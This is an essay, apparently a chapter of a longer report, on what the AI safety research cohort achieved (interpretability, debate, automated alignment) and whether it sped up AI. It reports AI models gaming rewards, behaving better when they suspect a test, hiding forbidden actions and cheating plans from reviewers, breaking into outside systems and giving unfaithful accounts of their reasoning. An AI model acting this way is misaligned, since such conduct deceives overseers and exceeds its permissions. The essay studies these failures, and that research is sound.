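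In the statement, Christiano put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, though he warned that these were rough expressions of belief. He was most worried about a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. Companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which might lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He thought that if AI also takes over AI research, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the previous nine years, leaving people little time to fix problems. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

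Another commenter, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, was so disappointed that he resigned his membership of Constellation, the shared office in Berkeley. He thought joining the board committed Christiano not to discuss AI companies honestly. Others asked whether Christiano had signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2021. Christiano confirmed that he had, and that he had never mentioned it publicly. He said he held no OpenAI shares and had held none when he entered government. One of the people who had asked found his explanation reasonable, but for years readers had not known about the agreement and had taken his silence about OpenAI to be that of an independent expert.

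He has continued to sound alarmed since joining the board. In November, speaking for himself, he said there was a reasonable chance that within six months an AI disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. He was warning about AI in general, which is much easier for a board member to do than to say his own company should stop.

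## What has the cohort's safety research achieved?

By late 2026 the cohort's research had given developers ways to identify some of the concepts inside a neural network and had made some progress on helping people check answers they can't judge alone. Both kinds of method sometimes work, but neither can yet show that a powerful model is safe.

### Concepts inside a network

In March 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published "Zoom In", a study of a network that recognises images. They traced how the network detects cars. One layer has neurons that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. In the next layer, windows near the top of the picture and wheels near the bottom make a car neuron more active, while wheels near the top make it less active. They called a group of connected neurons like this a circuit.

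Many neurons were harder to make sense of. One responded to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. A network seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons and uses each neuron in many patterns. Researchers now separate the patterns with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the first one's activity:

f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Vf + c

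loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

Here x lists how active the neurons in one layer are as the model reads a token, and f is a much longer list. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W, V, b and c are numbers the autoencoder learns, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x from f. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large entries in f, so most of them end up at zero for any given token. Researchers call each entry a feature and work out what it represents by looking at the text that activates it.

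In 2023 Anthropic found features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew in a tiny language model. In May 2024 it extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English text, Japanese text and photographs. When researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. This showed that the feature affected what the model wrote and didn't just coincide with the topic.

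By March 2025 the team could trace how features affect one another. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered Sacramento. When it added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, which shows that a model can give a wrong account of how it reached a right answer.

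### Checking models before release

In 2025 Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether investigators could find a flaw they hadn't been told about. They trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when users wouldn't want it, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong. Three teams succeeded, and interpretability tools helped. The fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. Because the successful teams could also search the training data, the experiment doesn't show how well interpretability would have worked by itself.

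Anthropic has since used these methods on models it was about to release. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so some of its good behaviour had depended on recognising a test. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that early versions of Claude Mythos Preview had, in rare cases, done something forbidden and tried to hide it. Features associated with concealment were active at the time, even where the model's written reasoning left its intentions unclear.

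These are useful results, but interpretability researchers themselves doubt how far to trust the methods. Anthropic's team said in 2025 that its circuit tracing gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts it had tried. In the same month, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than a much simpler method, the linear probe, and made the autoencoders a lower priority. A linear probe learns from labelled examples to recognise one pattern, so somebody has to know what to look for. Other researchers trained autoencoders on networks with random parameters, which had learned nothing, and got features that scored about as well on a standard measure of interpretability. Julius Adebayo had found a similar problem with explanations of image classifiers years before.

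Marks wrote in a comment on *What just happened?* that many interpretability researchers consider their own field unhealthy and full of "shoddy work and illusory progress". He thinks practical uses are a good test of which insights are real. Richard Ngo admires Olah's early circuits work, partly because most machine learning researchers had previously treated networks as black boxes, but he doesn't extend the praise to sparse autoencoders. By Marks's standard, interpretability has had modest success. It gives investigators leads that they might not get from a model's words, but they can't rule out deception just because they find no sign of it.

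### How debate is supposed to work

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed making scalable oversight possible by training two AI systems to argue against each other while a person judges which one gave the most true and useful information.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debating where a person should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person doesn't need to remember passports or know about the faster service, because each debater has a reason to bring up whatever hurts the other's case. The debate ends when one side has nothing to add that could change the person's mind.

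All this depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether this is true of people, but it is true of some mathematical problems. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below 2^100, which is about 10^30 and too many numbers for anyone to check. Alice must give a separate count for each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of those counts must be false too, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After about 100 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge can test whether it is prime. In general, if both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle a far larger class of problems this way than by checking one system's answers.

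"AI safety via debate" (2018) first tested its method with a simple image classifier that judged handwritten digits from only six pixels of each image. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw random pixels and 88.9% of the time when two competing agents chose the pixels.

One gap in the theory was that the honest debater might need an impossibly large amount of computation to defend a true answer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed rules under which the honest side needs only a manageable amount, even if the dishonest side can use exponentially more. Beth Barnes's experiments with human debaters at OpenAI showed that a dishonest debater can also make an argument so complicated that its opponent knows it contains a mistake but can't find it. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and a colleague published a protocol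 that deals with this problem under certain assumptions. Ngo, who hasn't yet evaluated this mathematics, says debate is the only approach to scalable oversight with substantial theoretical results.

### Debates with real judges

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about short stories the judges couldn't read. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help, and weaker language models acting as judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with language models as judges. When the judge could see all the information the debaters had, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the benefit in the story experiments probably came from debaters quoting passages the judge couldn't otherwise see.

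Researchers also compared debate with a single AI adviser, which is closer to how people use chatbots. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises these experiments as favouring debate when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. That condition makes debate look better than it might in practice, since a chatbot normally chooses which answer to give.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed this handicap in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. They tried five pairings of models. In three, adding the critic made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong solution. In the other two, it made no difference. The critic in those two was no better than the judge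 at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge summarised the criticism as an opinion instead of checking it. Dropping the later rounds of debate had no measurable effect, so one independent critique gave most of the benefit with less computation. Because they tested only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues present their explanation of why the critic helped in only three as a hypothesis.

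Studies with people have been more encouraging, though not uniformly. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges with differing beliefs about COVID-19. After a debate, people judged 70.1% of claims correctly, while language models imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were correct on 78.5%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used obscure scientific subjects and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single adviser made no significant difference. Each question had two answers, so even after reading a whole debate, people did only a little better than guessing. Combining several people's judgements by weighted voting raised accuracy to 65.3%.

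Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges. In one comparison, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be chance. These mixed results are a problem for developers because people are too slow and expensive to judge the number of debates that training would require.

Until recently, researchers had mostly tested debate without using the results to train models. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 that did. In one, training with a weaker model as judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the other, Kenton and colleagues found that models trained through debate gamed their reward less than models trained on ordinary AI feedback. This finding is the first evidence that debate works in training as Irving and colleagues hoped in 2018.

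Debate is still a long way from a guarantee of safety. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to stop an AI system that does research from sabotaging a company's work. The system must have become good at debate, that skill must make it mostly honest, it must stay honest once in use, and the work must be able to tolerate some errors. Experiments so far have mainly tested whether skill at debate makes a system honest, and only on tasks much easier than the ones people worry about.

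### Handing the research to AI

Jan Leike has argued for years that AI systems should do much of the alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported the best evidence yet that they can do part of it. Agents built from Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). Five agents worked in parallel on each fault, reading the literature, proposing training methods, running each method for about half an hour on one chip and sharing their results.

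The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap to perfect behaviour it closed on three to five tests. They combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that closed none of the gap on one test scored zero overall. They rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger.

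For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. Giving new agents a human idea to start from didn't help them.

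Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison. The people couldn't test an idea and improve it, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each fault. The best of 150 noisy scores will also be somewhat inflated. Researchers at leading companies might have done better with more time and resources. The agents were much cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a person.

In a further test, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on alignment, close to the 72% of the version Anthropic released. The score covers only the same ten faults, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

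The method needs good tests, and there may be none for the most worrying failures. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which Irving co-wrote, argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to check. AI systems doing this research could, even without trying to deceive anyone, produce convincing work with mistakes that neither people nor other AI systems notice. A developer would then be confident in an unsafe model. Ngo thinks a model that gets better at alignment research will also get better at capabilities research, so this work will speed up AI more than its supporters expect.

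### Do safety tests measure safety?

The same suspicion applies to safety tests. If a test's score rises whenever a company trains a bigger model, the company can report progress on safety without doing any safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked how often scores rise this way. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety led the study, was a co-author.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as MMLU and MATH. From these they calculated one capability score per model using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then checked whether models that ranked higher on capability also ranked higher on each safety test. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical. A negative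 figure means more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in debate experiments) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives helpful replies in conversation | 78.7% |
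| GPQA | Answers hard science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists tricks that people have written | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first five safety tests in the table are hard to distinguish from capability tests. A company that quotes its TruthfulQA score as evidence of safety is mostly reporting its model's general ability. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety tests they examined had this problem.

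Ren and colleagues go too far when they treat scalable oversight as little more than capabilities research under another name. Khan and colleagues used the QuALITY stories to test whether the same judge does better with a debate than without one, which can't be determined from a correlation across different models. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to drop such controls once a test becomes popular. That is a good reason to distrust a company's headline score, but not to distrust a careful experiment. Chen and colleagues, for example, compared each model with itself and checked that its general ability hadn't fallen, so a more capable model can't explain their improvements.

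The choice of measure can also change the result. Ren and colleagues looked at two measures meant to capture calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy and the other had a 20.1% correlation. The correlations therefore describe particular tests, not whole fields of research, and a low correlation doesn't make a test good. The study left out interpretability because that field had no well-established tests.

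The negative figures are the most useful because they show which problems bigger models won't fix on their own. Deliberate work has helped with one of these problems, jailbreaks. In 2025 Anthropic added separate models that screen what users ask and what Claude writes. In an automated test, the share of jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%, and refusals of harmless requests hardly increased.

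### How models behave in 2026

Current models usually refuse harmful requests, and people can read much of their reasoning, which helps them catch cheating. In the study of automated researchers, Chen and colleagues had another model read the agents' reasoning and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Others broke the rules and planned in plain English how to hide it from the reviewer. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating.

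Even a rate of 2.4% matters, because companies run agents in enormous numbers and some agents do far worse things than resubmit a method. This was the year OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Training a chatbot to refuse a request for a bomb recipe evidently doesn't ensure that an agent will stay within its permissions on a long task. Models also don't always write down what influenced them. When Anthropic added hints to questions in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only about a quarter of the time.

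Marks sees models' restraint, readable reasoning and help with safety research as signs that things could be much worse. He adds that each generation of AI only has to be safe and useful enough to help people make the next one safe. On this view, making a model slightly less likely to sabotage safety research is valuable even if nobody has solved alignment. He thinks safety work has brought many such improvements.

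Ngo attributes most of this to luck and doesn't count it as evidence for the strategy. He also objected that developers can't measure how close they are to losing control, so Marks's plan could seem to be working until it failed. He compared developers to a British governor in India, who stayed in power only while a much larger population remained divided. Copies of one model might cooperate far more easily than people do. Ngo thinks Anthropic's practice of giving every copy of Claude the same strong character could make the problem worse, because the copies might all fail together.

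Marks accepted that there had been plenty of luck. Safety researchers appear to deserve more credit for some of these advantages than for others. Models refuse harmful requests largely because people worked on it, using RLHF, written principles and screening. Readable reasoning owes more to luck, since developers had models reason in words mainly because it improved their answers. But safety research helped show how developers could lose this advantage. In 2025 OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat, and the model learned to keep cheating without writing the plan down.

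## Would AI have advanced more slowly without them?

People who think the cohort did more harm than good usually reason in three steps:

1. Members of the cohort did work that sped up AI.
2. Nobody else would have done that work as soon.
3. The time the world lost mattered more than the safety it gained.

The first step is hard to dispute, since Dario Amodei led the work on GPT-3 and safety researchers developed the human feedback methods that OpenAI used in ChatGPT. The second is much less certain. If Google would have built its own GPT-3 in the same summer, the cohort did not speed up AI, however bad its members' reasons were. The third depends on what people would have done with any extra years.

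### What rivals were building

Companies with no connection to the cohort were already making language models much larger than GPT-2.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion |
| Meena | Google | January 2020 | 2.6 billion |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion |
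| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion |
| GShard | Google | June 2020 | 600 billion |

T5 treated every language task as turning one piece of text into another, and its developers found that larger versions did better. Google's researchers noticed that the better a version of their chatbot Meena predicted the next word, the more sensible and specific people found its conversation. This was much the same lesson as OpenAI's scaling laws, and Google published it within days of them. Turing-NLG is weaker evidence because Microsoft had already invested in OpenAI and knew what OpenAI was doing. GShard was a translation system that used only a small part of its network for each word, so training it took much less compute than its size suggests. But it came out a month after GPT-3, so Google must have started on it before seeing OpenAI's results.

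OpenAI was still well ahead. Training GPT-3 took about ten times as much computation as training T5. The computation used in the largest training runs was then doubling roughly every six to ten months, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes 20 to 33 months. By this rough estimate, Google would have gone from T5 to GPT-3's level between mid-2021 and mid-2022, one to two years after OpenAI. The trend includes OpenAI's own models, so rivals might have taken longer without its example.

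### Who would have paid

Rivals had the skills to build a model like GPT-3 but were slow to commit the money. Google's leaders did not adopt Jeff Dean's plan for one giant model until after ChatGPT came out. In *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao writes that Facebook's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, disliked OpenAI's reliance on scale, and that Facebook's researchers had to piece together computing power for themselves. Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu took an interest in GPT-3 but treated large models as one more research project. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China would have got $1 billion for such a technology without first explaining what it would look like and what it was for.

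Hao concludes that this kind of AI could only have come from OpenAI, with its rich backers, its unusual ideology and Altman's talent for raising money. Richard Ngo objects in *What just happened?* that she doesn't take Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computing, seriously enough. If training a model costs $5 million in 2020 and the price of computing halves every two years, the same training costs about $600,000 by 2026, which many universities could raise. Somebody would have built a GPT-3 eventually. But cheaper chips don't explain why companies began spending billions when they did, and Hao has good evidence on that question.

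The history of Meena supports both of them. Google would not release the chatbot, and two of its creators, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left in 2021 to found Character.AI. They opened their own chatbot to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. So a large company did hold back, as Hao says, and its frustrated employees then released a chatbot without it. OpenAI still had some influence on their start-up, though, because investors had known about GPT-3 for more than a year when the company was founded.

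Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI, thought in 2022 that GPT-3 and the service OpenAI built on it had focused attention on large language models and made the field more competitive. In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, he wrote that OpenAI probably hadn't predicted this, and that doing so would have been "challenging, but not impossible". He stressed that he was unsure, but guessed that he would rather OpenAI slowed its capabilities work than sped it up.

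A few people did hold ideas back. According to Ngo, a pseudonymous researcher called Janus knew that language models do better when they write out their reasoning first, more than a year before the technique became common. She didn't publicise it much because she was worried about speeding up AI, but others found it anyway. Someone else, who had urged the open research group EleutherAI to keep quiet about it, now doubts that this made any difference. A simple idea that anyone with access to a model can stumble on won't stay secret for long. A training run like GPT-3's is harder to arrive at by chance, so refusing to do one could have delayed progress for longer.

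### One researcher or all of them

Estimates of how much the cohort sped up AI range from days to years, partly because they cover different numbers of researchers. Paul Christiano guessed that his own work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. A commenter on Ngo's post put the upper limit for the whole AI safety community at two to four years, which could be right even if Christiano's guess is too.

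Suppose three teams are each about to launch a similar chatbot, three months apart. If only the first team gives up, the public waits three more months. If all three give up, the public waits until somebody else builds one, which might take two years. Each team can truthfully say it made only a few months' difference, but together they might have made a difference of two years.

In 2022, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each trained a chatbot with human feedback, and safety researchers were closely involved in all three. Ngo points out that when these researchers told themselves someone else would do it anyway, that person was often another safety researcher with the same excuse. A commenter called this reasoning accounting fraud, because people take credit for the good they do but say the harm would have happened regardless. Another correctly replied that critics can make the opposite mistake.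 Anyone who blames safety researchers for a chatbot that others would soon have built should, by the same standard, credit them for safety work that others would soon have done.

However, the cohort could hardly have acted together. *did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to another of Ngo's posts, doubts that safety-minded people had enough influence to change the industry's course. They lost most of the big political fights inside OpenAI. Rivals were also close behind. In July 2024, Meta's free Llama 3.1 was one point behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a general index of AI capabilities, and a year later xAI's Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3. A promise by three careful companies to slow down would have achieved little unless Meta and xAI had joined.

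That argument is strong for 2024 but weak for 2019. Hao reports that ChatGPT persuaded Mark Zuckerberg to put Meta's full resources into the race, and xAI didn't exist until 2023. The cohort's earlier work helped create the competition that later made AI so hard to slow down. If its members had refused in 2019 to work on larger language models, models like GPT-3 would probably have come a year or two later. The delay to the investment boom is harder to estimate, but a similar figure seems reasonable.

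### The overhang argument

Defenders of the cohort argue that even if these researchers sped up AI, early progress makes later progress more gradual and therefore safer.

In 2008, years before this cohort was recruited, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson discussed what might happen if somebody worked out how to build powerful AI when cheap hardware was already plentiful. The inventor could copy and enlarge the system at once, and it might go from harmless to dangerous before anyone could react. This unused computing capacity is called an overhang. Some people later concluded that developers should use it up early, while AI was still too weak to do much damage.

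Christiano applied the idea to money and know-how as well as hardware. He compared neglected investment to "dry tinder", because once people saw what AI could do, they would rush to invest and make all the easy improvements at once. He also thought it would be significantly better for the training runs that produce transformative AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion. A developer that had just spent $1 billion on a breakthrough might find $10 billion for the next model within a year or two. After a $10 billion breakthrough, the same tenfold increase would require $100 billion, which hardly anyone could raise quickly.

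Nobody in this debate denies that early work brings dangerous AI sooner. The claim is that the last stretch, from models that frighten people to models that could seize control, takes longer if it begins earlier, because there are fewer chips in the world. Time in that stretch could be unusually valuable, because researchers could study nearly dangerous models and governments would finally be paying attention.

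Altman's version of the argument, which Ngo remembers hearing from him in person in 2022 or 2023, was that faster progress in algorithms would reduce the overhang of computing power. AI should make full use of the world's chips now, so that it can't suddenly catch up with them later. Then Ngo learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, and concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Altman may just have changed his mind, but he can't have been relying on a shortage of chips to keep progress gradual while trying to end that shortage.

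### Why the argument has got weaker

People build on earlier work, so starting sooner normally means getting further. Using up an overhang slows later progress only if something important remains scarce. Ngo complains that people in AI safety found reasons to speed up nearly every input to AI, including algorithms, investment, public awareness and American visas for AI researchers. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the supposed bottleneck was always whatever nobody in AI safety had yet decided to work on.

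Hardware was the resource most likely to stay scarce. But ChatGPT helped set off a huge building programme, so the attempt to use up spare hardware helped create far more of it. According to figures Ngo cites, AI investment accounted for 39% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and five technology companies were spending more on equipment and buildings than the whole world invested in oil and gas production. Tom's Hardware put the 2026 investment plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion, 77% more than the year before.

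Part of Christiano's argument still holds. He had hoped that little room would be left for a sudden jump in spending, and there isn't much. Another tenfold increase would take those four companies' spending to more than $7 trillion a year, equal to nearly a quarter of the American economy.

The prospect of AI systems doing AI research is a bigger problem for him. If they can find better algorithms quickly enough, each generation could speed up the next without new chips. People call this a software-only singularity, and Ngo says Christiano himself now takes it seriously. Ngo doesn't expect it, but he argues that those who do can no longer count on a hardware shortage to slow the final stage of AI progress.

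One defender replied that even then a smaller stock of chips would help, since AIs doing research need chips to run and to conduct experiments. That is true, but another commenter pointed out that this feedback could begin in the next two or three years, when the supply of chips will probably be growing fastest. If so, the cohort helped bring the dangerous period forward to about the worst possible time.

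Some people who once accepted the argument have changed their minds. One commenter, who still encourages people to work at AI companies, had found it extremely convincing but now thinks that if the enthusiasm for language models had begun four years later, progress afterwards would not have been much faster. Sam Marks of Anthropic, who defends much of Christiano's record, said that the arguments about overhang "seem bad or half-baked in retrospect". A boom starting in 2026 might have been even steeper than the one that started in 2022, but nobody has shown this, and the possibility is a weak justification for having sped things up.

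### What happens to the time for safety research

Even without an overhang, making an impressive AI system appear sooner might help safety, because such systems attract people to the subject. To see what this depends on, suppose 100 people work on AI safety until a striking system appears, and 1,000 do so afterwards. If nobody speeds up AI development, the system appears in 2022 and dangerous AI follows in 2030. The table counts researcher-years (one person working for one year) from 2016 until AI becomes dangerous.

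| What happens | Striking system | Dangerous AI | Researcher-years | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody hurries | 2022 | 2030 | 8,600 | none |
| System comes two years early and danger still follows eight years later | 2020 | 2028 | 8,400 | 200 fewer |
| System comes two years early and the date of danger doesn't move | 2020 | 2030 | 10,400 | 1,800 more |
| System comes two years early and also sets off a boom | 2020 | 2027 | 7,400 | 1,200 fewer |

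In the second row, the world loses two quiet years with 100 researchers in each. In the third, 900 extra people start work two years sooner. Everything else is the same, so whether hurrying helps depends only on how far we assume the date of danger moves when the striking system comes two years early. With these numbers, hurrying helps if that date moves by less than about 1.8 years and hurts if it moves by more.

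A commenter on Ngo's post argued for something like the second row. The commenter said that companies will sooner or later have an accident like the break-in at Hugging Face, and everyone will then see the problem. People will get the same amount of time after the accident whether it comes early or late, so speeding up AI only removes time before it. The commenter valued that earlier time because researchers can spend it on obscure problems that no company has a commercial reason to solve. Another commenter objected that an accident bad enough to make a company fix its product may not be bad enough to make the world stop and wait for a solution. If so, nobody can rely on getting the same amount of time afterwards.

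The third row applies only if something other than AI research, such as a steady fall in chip prices, determines when AI becomes dangerous. That was a reasonable guess in 2016. It is much less plausible now that investors have responded to each impressive model by paying for larger ones, a pattern closer to the boom in the last row.

Counting researcher-years leaves a lot out, however. A year spent studying Claude may teach someone more than a year spent studying GPT-2, in which case the later years deserve more weight. On the other hand, some ideas take one person ten years, and adding more people won't produce them in a single year. If the hardest problems are of this kind, the number of years matters more than the number of researchers.

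### Ngo's complaint and the replies

Ngo published *What just happened?* in August 2026. He belongs to the cohort and includes himself in much of the criticism. He doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he doesn't think anyone can reliably judge the counterfactuals involved.

He criticises how people reasoned. He says they set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities, then did a great deal to advance capabilities. At each step, they justified their choice by describing what would otherwise have happened. Nobody could check these claims, which nearly always supported taking the exciting or prestigious job. He calls the tendency to produce the opposite of what one intends "pessimization", and thinks that neither people who have it nor a community that never holds them to account can be trusted with great power.

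Ngo therefore wants people to treat such justifications as rationalisations unless the person offering them has shown unusual integrity, for example by criticising an employer. One of his examples is Christiano's defence of RLHF, which Ngo says didn't originally mention ChatGPT, the most important product that RLHF might have affected.

A commenter replied that Ngo can't leave out the size of the harm. The people he criticises mostly agreed that speeding up AI was bad in itself, but thought other benefits outweighed it. To show that they reasoned badly, he would have to weigh the harm against those benefits. Ngo said he couldn't do that, and was instead pointing out that their arguments were slanted and inconsistent. This is a fair way to show that somebody is rationalising. But the claim that people achieved the opposite of what they intended is about results, so he can't avoid counterfactuals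 altogether.

The same commenter doubted that the cohort had achieved the opposite. Effective altruism hasn't made life worse for farm animals just because some of its members work on the distant future instead, and safety researchers may likewise have left alignment better off even if they did less for it than they could have. Another critic largely agreed, finding it implausible that AI of today's ability would be better aligned if the safety community had never existed. But the critic thought it might well be better aligned if the same people had refused to do capabilities work, since most of Anthropic's staff, for example, could have been doing alignment research at small organisations. This charge is milder than Ngo's and easier to defend, although it assumes that somebody would have paid for those organisations.

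Marks told Ngo that he follows roughly the same policy as Christiano and Jan Leike did, and that he should stop if they made things worse. He promised not to argue that this time would be different. But he wasn't convinced that they had, and he asked Ngo for a careful account of the benefits, which he thought Ngo had assumed were close to zero. Ngo answered that this would again mean judging counterfactuals. Neither had an estimate, so they went on to argue about whether the good outcomes so far were due to skill or luck.

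In early 2023, a Prague research group that Jan Kulveit helps run discussed several ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them space to work through a problem. The group thought these ideas would mostly advance capabilities, so it published nothing and worked on theory. For the next few years, it had trouble raising money and keeping staff. Kulveit said that people get almost no credit for what they decline to do. This also distorts the history of the cohort, since nobody can count the researchers who turned down a job at OpenAI or kept a discovery to themselves.

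A commenter told Ngo that Yudkowsky, one of the harshest critics of AI companies, had very much liked an early RLHF paper, which turned out to be the 2020 paper on summaries. Yudkowsky explained that he had been happy to see researchers realise in advance that the method would break under too much pressure, and then measure how much it could take. Ngo said this moved him a little from thinking that the work had gone predictably wrong towards thinking that it had been a reasonable bet at the time.

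Few of the people Ngo names have answered him in public. One reply is almost certainly from Leo Gao, an OpenAI alignment researcher whom Ngo had praised. Gao thought the post described the period well but not his own reasoning. He remembers telling colleagues at the time that WebGPT's supposed benefit for honesty was a poor reason to build it, and saying "i told you so" when OpenAI began investing heavily in chips.

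By the second week of October, no comment under the post was recognisably from Christiano, Irving or Amodei. Christiano has published his reasons for working on RLHF, and Irving has written briefly about his unease at speeding up AI. Amodei made the case for scaling in a long document around 2018 but has never released it, so outsiders can't compare what he expected then with what happened.
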